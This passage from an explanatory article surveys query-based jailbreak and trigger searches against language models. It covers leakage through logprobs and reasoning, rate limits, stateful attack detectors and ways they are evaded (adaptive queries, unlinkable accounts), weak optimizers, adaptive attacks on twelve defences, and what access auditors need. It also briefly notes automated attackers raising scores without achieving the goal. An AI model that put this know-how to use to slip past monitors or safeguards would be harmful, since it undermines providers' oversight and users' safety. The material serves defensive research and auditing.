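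*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes attackers who infer forbidden information from a series of replies from those who try to force a specific output. Limiting leaked information works better against the first kind of attack, which can succeed even when every reply looks harmless. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. A second model could often tell which of two stories went with the word. Telling the models to hide the word made them avoid related ideas, which was also detectable. The leak disappeared when the models wrote jokes instead of stories.

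*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) measured leaks of secret numbers from eight models that refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. Hiding logprobs doesn't stop someone inferring secrets this way, because the method works from ordinary text.

### What the experiments show without the theorem

The measured query counts, which don't depend on the proof, show that logits and visible reasoning made these attacks much faster on these models. For attacks that learned from earlier replies, the number of queries was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. This didn't hold for an attack that only kept paraphrasing the request. These measurements don't establish a minimum number of queries for other attacks.

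The estimates of the leak are difficult to interpret. In the jailbreak task, an automated classifier judged success from the reply alone, so logits can't add any information about the result beyond what the reply provides. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that logits or reasoning add about half a bit per query. They trained a small network to predict success from each set of outputs, so the increase probably reflects how much the extra outputs helped that network. Their method also tends to underestimate mutual information, so a provider that relied on the formula would think its service was safer than it is.

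The tenfold difference between text and logits depends on the attack as well. Kaneko and Baldwin call one of their methods GCG, but it computes no gradients. It tests tokens at one position at a time and keeps the one that makes a list of accepting words most likely relative to a list of refusing words. Logits provide these likelihoods directly, but with text alone the method has to estimate them by sampling replies, which takes more queries. A method designed for text may lose much less when logits are hidden, as search by comparison did on GPT-4o.

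But the figure of about a thousand queries may understate how many the text-only attacks needed if many of them reached the 2,000-query cap without succeeding.

### Rounding, noise and less random replies

A provider can also round the logprobs it returns, for example to the nearest 0.1. The searcher would still see a doubled probability, which raises the logprob by 0.69, but would miss many smaller improvements. This rounding changes a reported probability by about 5% at most, which most honest users could accept.

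Adding random noise harms both groups more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the searcher must average about three queries per trigger to detect a difference of 0.69 with 95% confidence, and about 135 to detect a difference of 0.1. For an honest user, noise of one standard deviation could make a probability of 60% appear as 36% or 99%. A provider could add the same noise whenever a customer repeats a query, so that averaging repeated queries doesn't help. The searcher might then average over slightly different wordings.

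*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes a more drastic form of randomness, in which the service sometimes returns an empty reply. This limits how much an attacker can infer from a given number of queries. However, someone searching for one successful input could repeat the queries that came back empty. If half the replies were empty, both the search and ordinary use of the service would take about twice as many queries.

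Kaneko and Baldwin made replies less random by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, separately, by limiting sampling to a smaller set of likely tokens. Both changes reduced the estimated leak and increased the number of queries needed. However, replies can become repetitive and dull, according to MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university.

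### Rate limits and account bans

The same article suggests that providers should treat disclosure as a budget. If a service reveals $I$ bits per query and allows $N$ queries an hour, an attacker can gain at most $NI$ bits an hour. This is a reasonable way to think about recovering a hidden string, but it doesn't give a minimum time for a jailbreak.

Rate limits can still slow a search. With a limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that needs a thousand queries takes ten days, while one that needs a few dozen finishes on the first day. An attacker with ten accounts could make the thousand queries in a day. The limit would slow some honest developers much more. At 100 queries a day, the prompt-improvement runs by Davari and colleagues would have taken between one and four months.

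A provider can instead look for the series of similar queries that a search produces. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on an image classifier. Their system keeps a temporary record of each account's queries and uses a neural network to measure how similar the pictures are. It compares each new picture with the 50 most similar ones in the record. If the average distance is too small, the system reports an attack, and the provider can close the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger a false alarm.

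Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but the system detected them repeatedly. One needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a system that needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its record after each detection. If every detection closed an account, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one photograph. When the researchers disguised the second attack's queries, for example by changing the brightness, it still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

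The provider's strongest argument for hiding outputs is that it makes an attacker's search longer and therefore easier to detect. The value of detection depends on how much each new account costs. *Blacklight* (2020) notes that its system detects only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with many accounts can continue. The system also can't detect a transfer attack, because the search runs on the attacker's own computer.

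Later systems did better at first. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that detectors such as Blacklight, which can reject a query that is too similar to a stored one, reduced the success of leading attacks to as low as zero. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes an attack that determines what the detector flags and then adapts its queries. On several datasets, this raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

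False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. At the 0.1% rate that Chen and colleagues used, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly flag about a thousand of them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which are naturally very similar. Developers who test small changes to a prompt create the same problem for a language model service.

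Some attacks on language models would also finish before a detector of this kind had enough queries to compare. PAIR is designed to succeed within about 20 queries, and its rewritten prompts may vary a lot in wording. A detector that needed fewer similar queries would react sooner but cause more false alarms. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) instead proposes a defence that is updated each time a rewritten prompt arrives. Against five attacks on three language models, it did significantly better than five earlier defences. However, a long run of similar prompts could push the updates too far in one direction, a risk noted in the paper.

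More recent work on language models shows how much defences depend on linking accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who split a harmful task into ordinary-looking requests, send them from accounts that the provider can't connect, and combine the answers. The study tested ten defences on 91 tasks. None stopped the attacks within the study's limits, which allowed a defence to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated requests. One attacker that learned by seeing which requests the service allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that followed a fixed plan.

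A search for a trigger should be easier to detect than this, because its queries usually resemble one another. But if the queries are spread across several accounts, a provider that can't connect those accounts may see only a few queries from each. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts to identities more reliably, or imposing a cost on opening new accounts. Either would make the service less private or less accessible for honest customers.

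### Hiding the reasoning

A model's reasoning can help a searcher because it may show why an attempt failed. In the Tuesday search, the model might write that it considered calling Tuesday blue but decided the user wanted a practical remark. The final answer would contain neither clue. The searcher could use these clues to write a better trigger, and a language model could automate this step.

Kaneko and Baldwin's result for visible reasoning may not apply to every reasoning model. For GPT-4o mini and the three OLMo 2 models, the "reasoning" was text they wrote when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 instead produces a separate reasoning trace before its answer, and that trace is closer to what commercial services now hide.

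Privacy is another reason to hide a model's reasoning. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models would reveal protected records about other people. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the final answer. When the researchers switched on reasoning for Qwen3 8B, the share of final answers with a leak fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies contained a leak in either the answer or the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

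Providers hide a model's reasoning partly to protect their intellectual property, since competitors could train their own models on it. Research from August 2026, publicized by Schneier's *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (2026), found that hidden reasoning could still be recovered from some commercial services. Hiding reasoning also makes the model's answers harder for honest users to check.

### What legitimate users lose

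Developers use logprobs to diagnose problems and to decide when to trust an answer. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, so a developer can accept answers above that level and have a person check the rest. Researchers also use logprobs to detect false statements or to see how further training has changed a model.

Without logprobs, these users must estimate probabilities by sampling, just as an attacker does. Estimating a probability of about 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 replies, even for a one-word answer. Doing this for 10,000 questions takes 2.5 million replies instead of 10,000. An attacker who needs only one successful input may face a much smaller increase, especially with a method designed to work from text alone.

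Providers can avoid some of the harm that hiding outputs does to honest users, who often need different probabilities from those a search needs. A developer who wants to know how confident the model was needs the logprobs of the words it wrote. A search for an input that triggers a particular reply usually needs the logprob of that reply, which the model would almost never write otherwise. A provider could therefore report logprobs only for the model's own words and not let customers force particular tokens. This would preserve many ordinary uses while removing much of what a search needs. Research that compares the probabilities of several possible answers would need more, so a provider could give approved researchers fuller access.

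## What access testers need and what a failed search proves

A successful search proves that a model has a weakness, because anyone can send the trigger again and check the reply. A failed search shows only that one optimizer, with a certain kind of access and budget, found nothing. A search with a better optimizer or a larger budget might still find a trigger that works.

Suppose a tester looks for a five-token trigger for "Tuesday is blue", tests 256,000 candidates (as many as a standard GCG run) and finds none that works. If the candidates were independent random draws, the tester could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 85,000 triggers works. More than 10¹⁸ of the 3 × 10²³ possible triggers could still work. A real search doesn't support even this weak limit, because an optimizer mostly tests small changes to triggers it has kept.

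### Optimizers that missed known solutions

A search can fail because no trigger works on the model or because the optimizer is too weak to find one. Testers can tell these explanations apart by running the optimizer on problems with known solutions, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023).

They had first attacked chat models with two gradient-based methods, GBDA and ARCA (a refinement of HotFlip). Even when they could change 30 tokens, the attacks made Vicuna write a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases.

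To build problems with known solutions, the researchers took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token the model wrote next. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always writes "Obama", but it may write a closing bracket if an earlier bracket is still open. They kept cases in which an unusual token appeared about once in a million tries, then asked each optimizer to find any sequence that produced it. Brute force had already found such a sequence, so a failure meant that the optimizer was too weak.

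ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. When the researchers let the optimizers change ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. The researchers used GPT-2, a small, older model, because brute force takes too much compute on larger models. They expected the optimizers to do no better on models with safety training.

Such a test also helps to show how much a failed search should change a tester's mind. Let $q$ be the probability, before the search, that a working trigger exists, and let $d$ be the share of existing triggers' problems that the optimizer solves. After a failed search, the probability that a working trigger exists is

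$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

If $q$ is 50%, a failure by ARCA lowers it only to 47%, while a failure by an optimizer that solves 95% of such problems would lower it to 5%. This assumes that the optimizer does as well on the real target as on the test problems, and it may not. The test problems also have to be easy enough to solve by brute force, so an optimizer could solve all of them and still miss rarer triggers.

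Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed where these had failed. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG made Vicuna-7B comply with 99% of prohibited requests. The two studies had different goals, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but the earlier failures were clearly poor evidence of robustness. The image experiments by Carlini and colleagues had already provided a hint of this. When they optimized pixels instead of tokens, they succeeded every time, including against models built on Vicuna.

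Other attacks can also fail even when the model is vulnerable. A transfer attack may fail only because the surrogate was a poor match for the target, and a gradient attack may fail because the defence obfuscates gradients.

### The case for giving testers more access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to a model's internals even if its customers will only see text. Safety testers want to know a model's worst-case behaviour, they reason, but cannot try every possible input. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model will never give a harmful response. The value of a failed search therefore depends on how thorough it was.

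More access allows a more thorough search because it adds methods without taking any away. A tester who has the weights can compute gradients, change activations and fine-tune the model, and can still send ordinary messages, run random search or try triggers from another model. This is hard to dispute as long as the tester can also use the finished service, since the weights don't include its filters or system prompt.

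The next premise is that these extra methods find failures that the others miss. Casper and colleagues point out that gradient searches produce unintelligible triggers that a person, or a search for natural-sounding text, would probably never try. Testers can also attack the activations directly, where some failures are easier to find, but this can raise false alarms because there may be no text that produces the same activations. Fine-tuning can expose a model's hidden abilities, since a few harmful examples can undo much of its safety training.

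Access to internals may provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A tester limited to text can only collect examples and look for a pattern. A tester with access to activations can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers to that difference. But the classifier may also fail because it is too weak, in which case this is another failed search.

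Attackers may also gain more access than the developer expects. Someone may leak the weights, or the developer may release them or start selling fine-tuning. Even attackers who only see the model's text output can keep trying for as long as the model is in use, while a tester may have a few weeks. Giving testers more access can partly make up for their shorter time.

Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by persuading the public or a regulator to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

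### Objections and ways to protect the weights

The most serious risk is that the weights leak. A thief could then run the model without the provider's filters and use every method that requires gradients. Auditors who see training data or internal documents might also reveal trade secrets. Developers also have less admirable reasons to refuse access, since a thorough audit could expose poor risk management and create legal liability.

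*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on testing the system as customers use it. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, with fewer risks than stronger access and results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. A trigger that works on the model's weights alone may fail against the service, for instance because a filter blocks it.

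The two positions are partly about different questions. More access helps a tester find out whether any harmful input exists. To learn whether a customer with 1,000 queries could find one, the tester should also attack the real service with the same access and query limit. Testers who have answered only one of these questions shouldn't claim to have answered both.

Testers can use gradients without holding the weights. Under the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe, the tester could send a trigger and a loss to the developer's servers, which would run the backward pass and return the gradients. The developer would need software and hardware for the backward pass, which a service that only generates replies doesn't require.

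The returned numbers could still leak part of the model. GCG's list of estimates for each position is the embedding table multiplied by a gradient, so every list is a weighted sum of the table's columns. If the embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 independent lists are enough in principle to recover the table up to a linear transformation, much as researchers recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models from their logits. A 500-step run with a 20-token trigger returns 10,000 lists. The server could greatly reduce this leak by returning only the 256 most promising tokens at each position, without their estimates, which is all that GCG needs from the gradient.

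Casper and colleagues recognize that some requests could let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights, and suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects. Another option is to give auditors a mock model and mock data. The auditors write and debug their tests on these, then submit the tests to be run on the real model.

Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, and financial auditors handle confidential records under contracts and legal duties. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could reduce the risk to about what employees already pose, especially since AI companies regularly hire from one another. But they note that a company may find it harder to enforce its rules on outsiders than on its own staff.

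It's unclear how much gradients help with text, even if developers can provide them safely. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's later benchmark, the gradient-free RAL came close to GCG, which uses gradients. If a developer can offer only a little extra access, a tester may gain more from a model with its filters switched off, the filter's scores, or a promise that the company won't suspend the tester's account than from gradients. Gradients are more useful for hard targets, such as exact random strings.

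### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences used special prompts, extra training, filters or hidden checks. Their designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had typically tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or with general-purpose optimizers on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and adapted an attack for each defence, and most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

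They used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient search used GCG. They ran it against only one defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write triggers from feedback on its earlier attempts. It succeeded 98% of the time against the defence that they had also attacked with GCG, and they used it against three others.
- Search used a language model to rewrite promising triggers, with up to 800 queries per test case. On the models that the researchers highlighted, it succeeded at least 90% of the time against seven of eight defences and 71% against the other.
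- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The study is strong evidence that the original tests were too weak, but it isn't a controlled comparison of attack methods. It compares gradients and reinforcement learning directly on only one defence, where they scored 96% and 98% respectively. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

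Their results for GPT-5 mini show how misleading a fixed list of attacks can be. The standard prompt-injection attack never succeeded against this model, even with no added defence, so a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that the model was robust. Search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, and between 47% and 81% of the time when defences were added.

Knowing how a defence works can also help testers. Against one defence on Llama-3.3-70B, search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. A developer can give testers this information without exposing any weights.

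People still found attacks that the automated search missed. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, but the other two did worse than the search. Human testing is worth adding, though these results don't show that a typical person would beat the search.

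The automated attackers sometimes raised their scores without achieving the real goal, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. They also gave the attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, rather than how much effort an attack would take. A provider that relies on making attacks slow and easy to detect would need to measure that effort too. Successful searches for prompt injections often took few queries, with medians from 13 to 110 depending on the model and defence.

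Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove that a defence is robust, only that it has withstood determined attempts to break it.

### What outside evaluators received in 2026

Outside evaluators often receive more access than paying customers, but public accounts of that access rarely mention gradients. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recorded what OpenAI gave evaluators such as the American and British government institutes. The highest level of access included models with the safety filters switched off, as well as "helpful-only" or base models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access before a release lasted two to three weeks.

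With the filters off, testers can measure how well the model itself refuses. They can't use a helpful-only model for this, because it has no refusals to overcome, but they can use it to find out what an attacker could obtain after a successful jailbreak.

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI systems, examined whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies that develop them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. According to METR's posts, collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, it could test internal models and read their chain of thought. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control.

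Testers have also examined the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's *Featured Research* lists one such test at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on a similar test at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. These projects show that companies can let outsiders test internal systems without publishing the details, though neither project was a search for triggers.

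In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, these evaluators should be able to check safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month, executives of both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

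It is hard to tell which search methods "employee-level" access allows, because an employee's access depends on the job. Someone who can interview staff and watch a training run may still be unable to compute a gradient.

The evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled.

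CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors in October. The company had recently dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

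Regulation is starting to cover some testers' access to models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that, from 2028, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified evaluators have adequate access, information and time. "Adequate" could mean anything from unfiltered text to gradients, so readers of an audit still need to know exactly what access the auditors had.

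### What a robustness report should state

Casper and colleagues call on auditors to disclose their access and methods, because readers need this information to interpret the results properly. A useful report on a search over inputs would cover at least the following.

| Item | Details to state |
|---|---|
| Access | What the testers could send and read, which filters were active, and what they knew about the defences |
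| Loss | What the search tried to minimize, including any target reply |
| Optimizer | The method and its settings, any tuning or adaptation to the defence, and its success rate on problems with known solutions |
| Budget | Queries and computation per test case, the number of restarts, and the time and people involved |
| Starting template | The text the search started from, and how often it worked with an unoptimized trigger |
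| Judge | Who or what scored the replies, and how often those scores matched human labels |

A test report should name the optimizer and explain why it was chosen. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, common safety benchmarks have been slow to adopt stronger optimizers, losses and templates, which can make a defence look better than it is. The report should also describe the system tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. A company that changes the model or its filters after the test therefore can't assume that the old result still holds.

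Testers can report all of this without publishing any working triggers. For the Tuesday search, "we found no trigger" gives a reader almost no information. In a better report, the testers would say that they had access to gradients and ran GCG three times from random five-token triggers, for 500 steps each, to minimize the cross-entropy of "Tuesday is blue". They would add that none of the final triggers produced that exact reply in 100 attempts, and that the same procedure had solved 60 of 100 comparable problems with known solutions. A reader who had put the chance that a working trigger exists at 50% could then lower it to about 29%.
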